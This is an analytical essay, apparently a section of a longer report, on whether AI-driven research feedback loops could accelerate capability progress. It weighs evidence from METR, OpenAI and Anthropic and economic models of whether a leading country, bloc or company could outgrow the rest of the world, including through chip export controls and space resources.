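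Other technologies can also join the loop. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) study the general case, in which several technologies improve one another. A version with only software and chip design shows the idea. Progress accelerates if

s × r_S + h × r_H > 1

The symbols r_S and r_H are the yields of research in software and in chips. The symbols s and h are the percentages by which research effort in each field rises when total AI capacity rises by 1 percent. Suppose r_S is 1.2 and s is 0.55. Their product is 0.66, which is below 1, so progress from software alone would slow down. Suppose also that r_H is 5 and h is 0.1, which adds 0.5. The total is then 1.16, so progress accelerates even though neither loop could achieve this alone. These numbers are illustrative, and a loop that depends on new chips would be delayed by the time factories need to make them.

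### What a three-month lead is worth

If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a company three months ahead is 0.83 doublings ahead, so its systems are about 1.8 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead amounts to 6.5 doublings, so its systems are about 90 times as capable.

The figure of 3.6 months comes from METR's measurements of the longest task that a model can usually complete. If a rival's model could handle jobs that take a skilled person 27 hours, a leader's model that was 1.8 times as capable could handle jobs of about 48 hours, a difference most customers would hardly notice. A model 90 times as capable could handle jobs of about 2,400 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

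This calculation treats capability as a single number with the same meaning at every level. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such number exists. A rise of one degree Celsius always means the same increase in heat, but a small rise in an AI benchmark score may reflect a large gain in what a system can do, or hardly any. A test can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better.

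Even the best single measures miss a lot. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, predicted text about equally well after their first stage of training, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capabilities and GPT-4o scored 127 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model's successful attempts at problems.

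The factor of 90 also doesn't account for how many chips each side has. A rival with weaker models but ten times as many chips might still do more of the work that weaker models can handle. The factor also doesn't measure what the leader could do with its advantage. Being 90 times better at software engineering might be decisive in a cyber attack, but it would not supply a country with food or transport its troops.

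The leader's advantage may not last. If software progress slows near its limits, a rival three months behind would reach roughly the same level three months later. The leader would have to turn its advantage into something more durable, such as weapons, within those three months.

### How much research can AI do?

METR timed skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

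This is strong evidence that AI can take over long programming tasks, though someone still has to check the work of a model that fails half the time. It is weaker evidence about whether the research itself is getting faster.

OpenAI's agents are also doing more of its staff's work unaided. They completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March, according to company figures reported in the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026).

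Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's research in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which may misjudge who contributed the important ideas. Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But he extrapolated from only half a year of data, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

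The share of research work that AI does also differs from how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the other 74 percent took as long as before, research would be only 35 percent faster. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with research that people lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise what AI does.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

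METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure the speed-up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that the company's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

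The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4.

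METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the change. It also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could have helped other developers. The results still surprised people who had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already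 crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

Tadepalli thinks METR attributed too much of the acceleration in progress to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and that computing power accounts for some of the acceleration. In Greenblatt's model, labour alone would have to rise about 3.5-fold to double the pace of progress, but if computing power for experiments also doubled, labour would only have to double. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't address this objection, because a company can use far more computing power for experiments without making its final training runs any larger. Davidson, by contrast, assumes that labour growth has accelerated while growth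 in computing power has not.

A different explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. On *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer says that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step. Anthropic's scores showed a similar speedup only in late 2025. The writer questions whether AI coding agents caused Anthropic's speedup, since OpenAI had one of about the same size before such agents were any good.

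This seriously challenges the claim that AI caused the change. METR itself thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80 percent estimate applies to the later period. Both explanations could be partly right, but a one-time speedup at each company is very different from continued acceleration across the industry.

### A sudden improvement in pretraining

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, Pachocki (2026) argues that a model's loss in pretraining is key to understanding progress in AI. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures the model's prediction errors and is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what actually comes next.

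GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that METR fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same private sample of the company's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. From February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

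The break looks dramatic in large part because the earlier years were so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, although they came almost three years apart. During that time OpenAI made most of its gains in later stages of training. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so the gains from two years of ordinary human research arrived at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms.

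This explanation fits the timing better than a steadily strengthening loop does, because a loop should change the trend gradually, not abruptly. If the fall in loss came from clearing a backlog, it should slow within a year or so, whereas it should continue or steepen if AI is driving it.

Two capability indices do not show the break in trend seen in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers have suggested that this could be because models differ in how well they use extra words of output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

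Anthropic responded that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability, and that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high.

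A software intelligence explosion requires software to improve a great deal without much larger training runs, and if Kaplan is right, it can. However, algorithms improved while companies were also hiring researchers and buying chips for experiments. If efficiency tripled in a year, r was above 1 only if research inputs grew less than threefold. Kaplan's figures don't include the growth in those inputs, so r can't be calculated from them alone.

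### Can AI labour replace experiments?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, research eventually stalls however many AI researchers a company has. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weight on labour and computing power, even infinite labour could only double research effort.

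Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity in 2025 from the records of four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, labour replaced computing power easily, but when they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, it could hardly replace it at all. Both versions relied on a small amount of data from before AI could do much research, so neither is a firm guide.

The disagreement is partly about how large a model an experiment needs. If small models are good enough for testing ideas, more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. If researchers can learn what they need only from models as large as the best ones, more efficient software doesn't let the company run more experiments. More AI researchers could still help by designing experiments more carefully, finding bugs before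 a run starts and stopping failed runs early.

The 2026 evidence weakens the strongest form of the objection. Davidson notes that on this view, faster growth in labour makes little difference unless computing power grows faster too, yet Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace mainly by adding labour. Tadepalli's analysis would weaken that inference. Davidson also thinks computing power could become a bottleneck later, and has always considered this the most plausible version of the objection. With an elasticity of 0.5, a company could almost double its pace before hitting the ceiling, so a twofold speed-up cannot show how close the ceiling is.

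### Do ideas get harder to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad presents the best-known academic case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For instance, Nicholas Bloom and other economists estimate that keeping up the pace of progress in chips took about 18 times as much research effort by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. A research process that improves itself should face the same problem.

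The chip figures support Thorstad less than they seem to. An 18-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings, and over the same four decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of output, an r of about 5, even though ideas got harder to find. For the American economy as a whole, the same economists' estimates imply an r of only about a third. Thorstad's general point is sound, but it doesn't establish whether r is above 1 for AI software.

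Thorstad also points to bottlenecks and physical limits, and argues that growth in computing power does not bring equal growth in intelligence. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, steady improvement has taken exponentially more computing power. A millionfold increase in efficiency might therefore produce a much smaller improvement in what a system can do.

This objection is strong against anyone who equates a million times more computation with a million times more intelligence, but it is weaker against the feedback loop. The loop depends on how much research AI can do, and a small gain in intelligence may greatly increase that amount. Davidson thinks this has happened recently, with a moderate rise in capability scores bringing a large increase in useful research labour. Even if efficiency stopped improving after a hundredfold gain rather than a millionfold one, a leader who got there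 first would still have a large temporary advantage.

A more recent objection is that estimates of r based on past progress are too high. Many new training methods help large models much more than small ones. If a company invents a method and then increases its training compute, the method looks more valuable than it would have on the original chips. Training compute would hardly grow during a software explosion, so new methods would help less than they did in the past.

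In an example Davidson invented, a company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and another in 2026 with three times as many. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company had used its 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations, the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, so efficiency really rose 2.5-fold.

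Davidson thinks the difference is small because companies probably compare their models every few months, not across many years of growth in computing power. But a small correction can matter if r is close to 1. In this example, the gain measured in doublings falls by about a quarter, which would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9. Davidson has asked companies to publish the figures needed for the comparison, which they could do without revealing their methods.

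The 2026 evidence weakens the claim that ideas are already too hard to find, because progress sped up when that claim suggests it should slow down. How much it weakens the claim depends on what caused the speed-up. If AI added a lot of research effort, faster progress is roughly what anyone would expect and is little evidence about r. If AI added only a little, as Tadepalli's and nostalgebraist's arguments imply, each unit of effort produced more than before, which would suggest a higher r. Someone who doubts the link in Davidson's loop from AI to research effort therefore has some reason to be more confident in the link from research effort to progress.

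### The work that AI still does badly

Automating most of a job leaves the rest as a bottleneck. If AI did 80 percent of AI research instantly and people took as long as before on the remaining 20 percent, research would go at most five times as fast. For research to go 100 times as fast, people's share would have to fall to 1 percent.

The remaining work may be the hardest to automate. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in those fields, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Choosing what to study next is such a task, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

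METR tested this kind of judgement by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Supporters of the loop can reply that much of AI research is easy to check, because researchers can measure whether a training method lowers a model's loss or a program runs faster. An AI system with poor judgement about which ideas to pursue could therefore try a thousand of them. But testing that many uses more computing power, so weak judgement makes the shortage of chips worse. METR's time horizons undermine the objection that AI can't do long research tasks at all, but its tests of judgement don't rule out the narrower objection that AI is poor at choosing which ideas to pursue.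 A company where AI did almost everything else could still need a few hundred people who choose research directions well.

### Can rivals keep up by copying?

Even an intelligence explosion would not leave one company far ahead if its rivals could copy each advance quickly. Employees change jobs, researchers publish papers, and a competitor who knows that something is possible can often work out how to do it. In nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's breakthrough in 2024 gave it a lead, but Anthropic made a similar jump about a year later and is now improving faster than OpenAI.

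Rivals could tolerate a year's delay in copying the leader's advances because progress was much slower than it would be in an intelligence explosion. If capability doubled every two weeks, a rival would have to copy each advance within two weeks to stay within a factor of two of the leader, and hiring someone takes longer than that. A rival might keep up if its own AI researchers could rediscover the advance, but they would be worse than the leader's.

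The leader's security matters as much as its research, because a rival that stole its model's trained parameters could close the gap in a day. The rival would get the finished model without having to understand how the leader made it, and could set copies to work on the next one. But it would need enough chips to run many copies, and it would fall behind again unless it could keep stealing or keep pace on its own.

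AI companies are already careful about what they reveal. Pachocki writes that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. Anthropic's redactions hid most of METR's key evidence. If AI does more of the research, fewer people will understand each advance well enough to take that knowledge to a competitor. The evidence from 2026 doesn't show how fast rivals could copy the leader during an intelligence explosion, because the leading companies are still close together.

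Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any AI model they use internally. Competitors could then use the leader's best models for their own AI research and catch up. An outside body would have to check that companies were not withholding a better model. Cotra also sees a drawback to keeping rivals level, because a company in a close race has less time to make its systems safe.

Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A leader that stopped at a limit would give slower companies time to reach it. But Kaplan warns that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. When the limit rose, a company with several months of unused discoveries could advance much faster than one that had spent those months catching up.

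## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country that led in AI research would have better software than its rivals, but software alone doesn't produce physical goods or infrastructure. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether such a country could become economically dominant just by growing faster than everyone else, without invading anyone or breaking international rules. He thinks a country that produced more than 99 percent of world output could have a decisive strategic advantage. He calls his conclusions tentative and doesn't address whether other countries would use force to stop it.

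### Why accelerating growth favours the larger economy

Suppose one country produces 60 units of output and another produces 40, and both grow by 3 percent a year. After 50 years each economy is about 4.4 times as large, and the bigger one still produces 60 percent of the total. Exponential growth at the same rate leaves the relative size of the two economies unchanged.

One reason growth doesn't accelerate today is that a country can't turn its output into more workers. It can build more factories, but an extra factory is worth little if nobody is free to run it. Under full automation, a country could spend its output on AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for more AI systems and robots. Some of them would do research, so technology would improve faster too. Davidson argues that growth would then become superexponential. He illustrates it with this equation:

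Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's initial output, t is time, and k sets how strongly output raises the growth rate. A country's percentage growth rate is always k times its current output, so a country with twice the output has twice the percentage growth rate.

If k is 0.01 for the same two countries, then at t = 1 the leader produces 60 / (1 − 0.6), or 150, and the other produces 40 / (1 − 0.4), or about 67. The leader's share rises from 60 to 69 percent. At t = 1.5 they produce 600 and 100, and the leader's share is 86 percent. The equation gives the leader infinite output at t = 1.67, so it must stop being accurate before then.

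The smaller country follows the same path as the larger one, 0.83 units of time later. That delay stays constant, but the ratio between their outputs rises as growth speeds up. In Davidson's example, a country with 1.5 times its rival's output is about 14 years ahead when both grow at 3 percent a year. If output came to double every two years, it would double seven times in those 14 years, and the leader would be 128 times as large as its rival.

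A much smaller acceleration in growth would also put one country well ahead. With the same 14-year lead, growth of 10 percent a year would give the leader 79 percent of the two countries' combined output, and growth of 30 percent would give it about 97 percent.

Today, though, being large does not make an economy grow faster. The American economy is dozens of times the size of Denmark's, but the two have grown at broadly similar rates, because Danes can buy American goods and use American inventions. The equation describes countries that are cut off from one another, and most objections to Davidson's argument concern how real countries are connected.

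### Trade, and the comparison with Britain

If countries trade freely, they grow together as one larger economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the countries producing the other three-quarters could keep trading with each other and would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must have more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. With a majority, it could still trade but refuse any deal that would help the others catch up.

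Davidson argues that the United States might come to produce most of the world's output, citing Britain, whose share rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900. American output is now one-third of the rest of the world's. If it grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio would be 8 to 3, giving the United States 73 percent of the total. The same relative growth would give China about two-thirds.

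This comparison with Britain is generous, because it covers four centuries and much of Britain's rise came before the factories. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated Britain's share of world output at about 3 percent in 1700, 5 percent in 1820 and 9 percent in 1870. A rise like the one from 1700 to 1870 would take the United States to just over half of world output, but one like the rise from 1820 to 1870 would leave it below 40 percent. Britain's share then fell as Germany and the United States industrialised. For the United States to produce most of the world's output, AI would therefore need to have a larger effect than steam did, or spread to other countries more slowly.

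A bloc of countries could start much closer to a majority than a single country could. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5 percent of world output, by Davidson's figures. The bloc would lose its majority if Canada left, although South Korea and Taiwan could replace Canada.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

The equation also treats output as a single good, but a growing economy needs thousands of different goods, and no country makes them all. Without the Dutch company ASML, for instance, the United States would have to build its own lithography machines before it could make more of the most advanced chips.

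Neither side of the US–China rivalry is close to self-sufficient. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge that the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors and cloud computing, while China dominates critical raw materials and connected devices and leads in energy. The research firm Rhodium Group, which published the study, concludes that the United States cannot match China's scale without a coalition.

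Davidson replies that the leading country could accept the loss. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, a country with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half. It could also replace its foreign suppliers gradually, so that its growth slowed but its output never fell, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms. Davidson therefore adds the condition that the country must be willing to give up some output in the short term. He thinks this loss would be small if the economy were doubling every year or even every week.

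The first of these replies assumes that both sides lose the same proportion of their output. If the leader's output fell by two-thirds, from 60 to 20, and everyone else's fell by half, from 40 to 20, the leader would no longer have a majority. The sacrifice would matter little once growth was very fast, but the leader would need foreign machines most at the beginning, when it was still building the industry that would make growth fast.

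### How quickly could others copy?

Countries behind the leader can copy what the leader had to discover. Japan, South Korea and China each grew much faster than the United States for decades, largely by adopting technology that already existed. AI has spread in a similar way. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. An AI company's customers can also train their own models on its models' answers, and buyers of a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

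Davidson finds this the most convincing objection, mainly because companies in the leading country would want to sell their technology abroad. Suppose American AI systems could design far better robots. Most of the world's factories and factory workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a lot by showing a German manufacturer how to build the robots with the machines it already has. Those robots, and any robots they built, would be in Germany.

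Both companies and the American economy gain from this deal, but it also teaches Germans how to make the robots. That reduces America's future share of world output, and neither company bears that loss. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to forbid a huge number of profitable sales. Its own companies would resist, and so would voters, who would be poorer as a result and might object to shutting out other democracies.

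American companies might try to keep the advantage by owning the German factories. But the German government could still tax, regulate or, as a last resort, seize those factories.

Copying would have to keep getting faster to protect the other countries. In the earlier example, suppose copying halved the smaller country's delay, from 0.83 to 0.42 units of time. The leader's share at t = 1.5 would be 78 percent instead of 86, but it would keep rising towards 100.

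Human engineers would be too slow to copy the leader's technology, but the followers would have AI as well, and copying is usually easier than inventing because the copier starts with a working example. If both sides had equally good AI, whatever sped up invention should speed up copying by at least as much. The followers would struggle if an intelligence explosion had left their AI far behind. Even then, they would get comparable AI once the leader's software stopped improving quickly, and whether the leader stayed ahead would depend on how much industry it had built in the meantime.

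Davidson tentatively thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He can imagine a small group making that effort after seizing power and using obedient AI to run the government and the economy. He considers it more likely that the effort would come from a bloc of the United States and its allies that wants to outgrow authoritarian countries, or from a similar bloc led by China.

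During the industrial revolution, Britain tried to keep its technology from spreading abroad. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) recount in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that it banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left illegally. By the 1840s the policy looked futile, and Parliament repealed it.

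### Chip export controls as a test

American restrictions on AI chips are the closest modern equivalent. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and has since tightened the rules "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced*, 2026).

The broadest attempt to control exports of AI technology was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the trained parameters of some AI models. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it also relaxed its policy towards China. Officials used to presume that they would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's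 H200, but they now consider applications case by case if the exporter meets strict conditions, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

Chinese companies could also use data centres in other countries to rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule gave data centres that already had such customers 90 days to obtain a licence. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers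 will pass them on. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of calculations. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. The threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between buildings. It doesn't cover systems that recommend products or videos in shops and on social media.

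The United States has been slow to enforce its export controls on chips. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. American officials suspected it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The department did not put the company on its trade blacklist until November 2026. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. In an economy that doubled every few months, a two-year delay would make such controls useless.

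Export controls on AI chips have made computing power scarcer in China. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that they make it about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. It also estimates that China has about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. David Feith, who supports the controls, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

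Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published two weeks after the rule took effect, projects how far the controls could widen the gap. Strict enforcement would double it in 2027, when the United States would have 12 times as much computing power as Chinese companies could use, instead of 6 times. By 2030 the gap would depend just as much on China's own chip factories:

| American policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
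|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict export controls might therefore achieve nothing by 2030 if they pushed China to make its own chips quickly. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others make this argument against tighter controls. Wessner (2026) takes a middle position in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

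So far the controls have slowed the spread of chips much more than the spread of AI. Goujon and colleagues rate China and the G7 group as roughly equal in AI models, despite the large gap in computing power. Chips are also unusually easy to control, because only a few companies can make the best ones. A country that wanted to outgrow the world would also have to control robots, factory designs and AI services for years.

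### Would the winning bloc stay together?

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might then split. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the winners could then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the bloc.

Davidson gives several reasons why they might join anyway. Some people take risks, as coup plotters do. Members of the bloc might use AI to make binding promises to one another. A shared ideology might hold a bloc of democracies together, since a smaller group inside it would have no similar cause to unite around. And if the leader is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away.

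The last of these seems right, but the ideological reason is weaker than it looks. The United States accounts for 25 of the 50.5 percent in Davidson's democratic bloc, so a small further gain would let it outgrow its allies combined. European governments that noticed this would have good reason to keep trading with China, or to demand a share in American AI before agreeing to exclude anyone.

### Could growth become that fast?

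Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI that matches human workers to speed up growth significantly. Erdil and Besiroglu are more open to the idea. They put the odds of explosive growth, which they define as a rise in world output of at least 30 percent in a year, at about even by the end of this century.

Their main argument comes from standard models of growth. Let r be the yield of research, as in the analysis of AI software, and let d be the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines, including AI workers, grows by 1 percent. Growth accelerates if

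r + d > 1

For the American economy, r is only about 0.32, so research alone would not make growth accelerate. But if doubling the number of machines and AI workers could double output, d would be 1, well above the 0.68 needed for the condition to hold.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that rapid growth would not require new technology if AI workers were cheap enough. They estimated in 2023 that the hardware and electricity to match one human worker might cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by 30 percent a year. However, the amount of computing a human brain does is very uncertain. If it were ten times higher than they assumed, the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast.

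Resources that nobody can manufacture, such as land and energy, could keep d below 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that these limits are still far off. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy that people use, and buildings and roads cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land. That leaves room for output to grow perhaps a hundredfold. Growing that much in less than about 17 years would mean average growth of more than 30 percent a year.

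The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed an earlier report by Davidson in 2021, considers growth of 30 percent a year very unlikely. Those who think it is plausible often point out that growth has already risen tenfold, from about 0.3 to 3 percent a year, and could do so again. Jones objects that this ratio depends on an uncertain guess about ancient growth, which may have been close to zero. Growth has clearly risen by about 3 percentage points in the past, but never by anything close to the 27 more needed to reach 30 percent. At that rate, incomes would increase about 700-fold in 25 years. Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed modern growth in the same way. This is a good reason not to rule out 30 percent growth, but it is not evidence that it will happen.

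Jones's more important objection is that bottlenecks could limit growth. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Yet farming now makes up only a few percent of American output, because food became cheap as it became easy to produce. Spending shifts towards whatever remains difficult to produce. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster. Some research is also slow, because scientists may have to build a new particle accelerator before they can test a theory.

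Bottlenecks matter less the more easily people can do without whatever is scarce. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson, using a common estimate of how well one task can substitute for another, got a fourfold increase. Erdil and Besiroglu get larger gains because their model allows workers to move to the tasks that AI can't do. Output rises 100-fold if a tenth of tasks remain for people. If a quarter remain and substitution is very difficult, it rises only eightfold, or about 11 percent a year if the increase took 20 years.

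Recent economics papers disagree about how much automation would speed up growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model an economy in which output depends on "weak links", the tasks that improve slowest. Automation accelerates growth in their model, but output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19 percent higher by 2060. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes instead that AI can do all economically valuable work. Every task that would hold back growth is then automated, and output rises in line with computing power.

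The two models are compatible because Jones and Tonetti's results apply while people still do essential work, and Restrepo's apply once people no longer do. Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world therefore depends mainly on how long the last essential tasks take to automate. If automating them takes 50 years, other countries will have plenty of time to copy the leader.

Bottlenecks in consumer services may also matter less to a struggle for power than to national income. A shortage of nurses and good restaurants could hold a country's measured output to ordinary growth even as its government doubled production of chips, robots and steel and the country pulled far ahead in heavy industry. But mines, power stations and factories take time to build too, and China's fastest growth during its industrial expansion was about 15 percent a year.

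### Could a company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow everyone else, and judges it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating its research before its rivals do and then buying most of the world's AI chips, or by persuading the government to regulate in its favour. It would then control nearly all of the world's intellectual labour, but hardly any of the world's factories.

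The world's stock of machines, buildings and other productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, so the company couldn't buy half of it. It would need capital that reproduced itself, such as robots that build robots. Davidson supposes it acquires $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. If the stock doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion by then. If it doubled every year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AI matches human workers, it would reach less than $2 trillion. Davidson later decided the company's AI would be much better than human workers by the time it started building, so faster doubling was more plausible than he first thought.

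A company has one advantage over a country in that its managers can refuse any sale that would help competitors. But it would depend on other companies for its first factories. The chip-equipment maker ASML, for example, could demand a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and work with a rival. The government would also have to let a private company build up enough industry to threaten it.

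### Resources in space

An economic lead could be temporary even if the leader produced 90 percent of world output. Technology presumably has limits, and the leader's growth would slow once it reached them. Other countries would reach the same limits later, and each country's share of world output would move back towards its original level.

The leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected the rest could have vastly more energy than all the others combined. Davidson's more cautious claim is that space could make an existing lead permanent. A country that produced 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of the solar system's resources, and its rivals could not catch up because nothing would be left to claim.

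A bolder claim is that a country with, for example, 60 percent of world output could take more than 90 percent of the resources in space because it got there first. Davidson leaves this open. Some evidence suggests that a country's early lead in space can be out of proportion to its economy. In 2024 one American company, SpaceX, put more mass into orbit than the rest of the world combined. But its success did not stop China from launching rockets, and a country would have to keep others out to claim nearly all of these resources.

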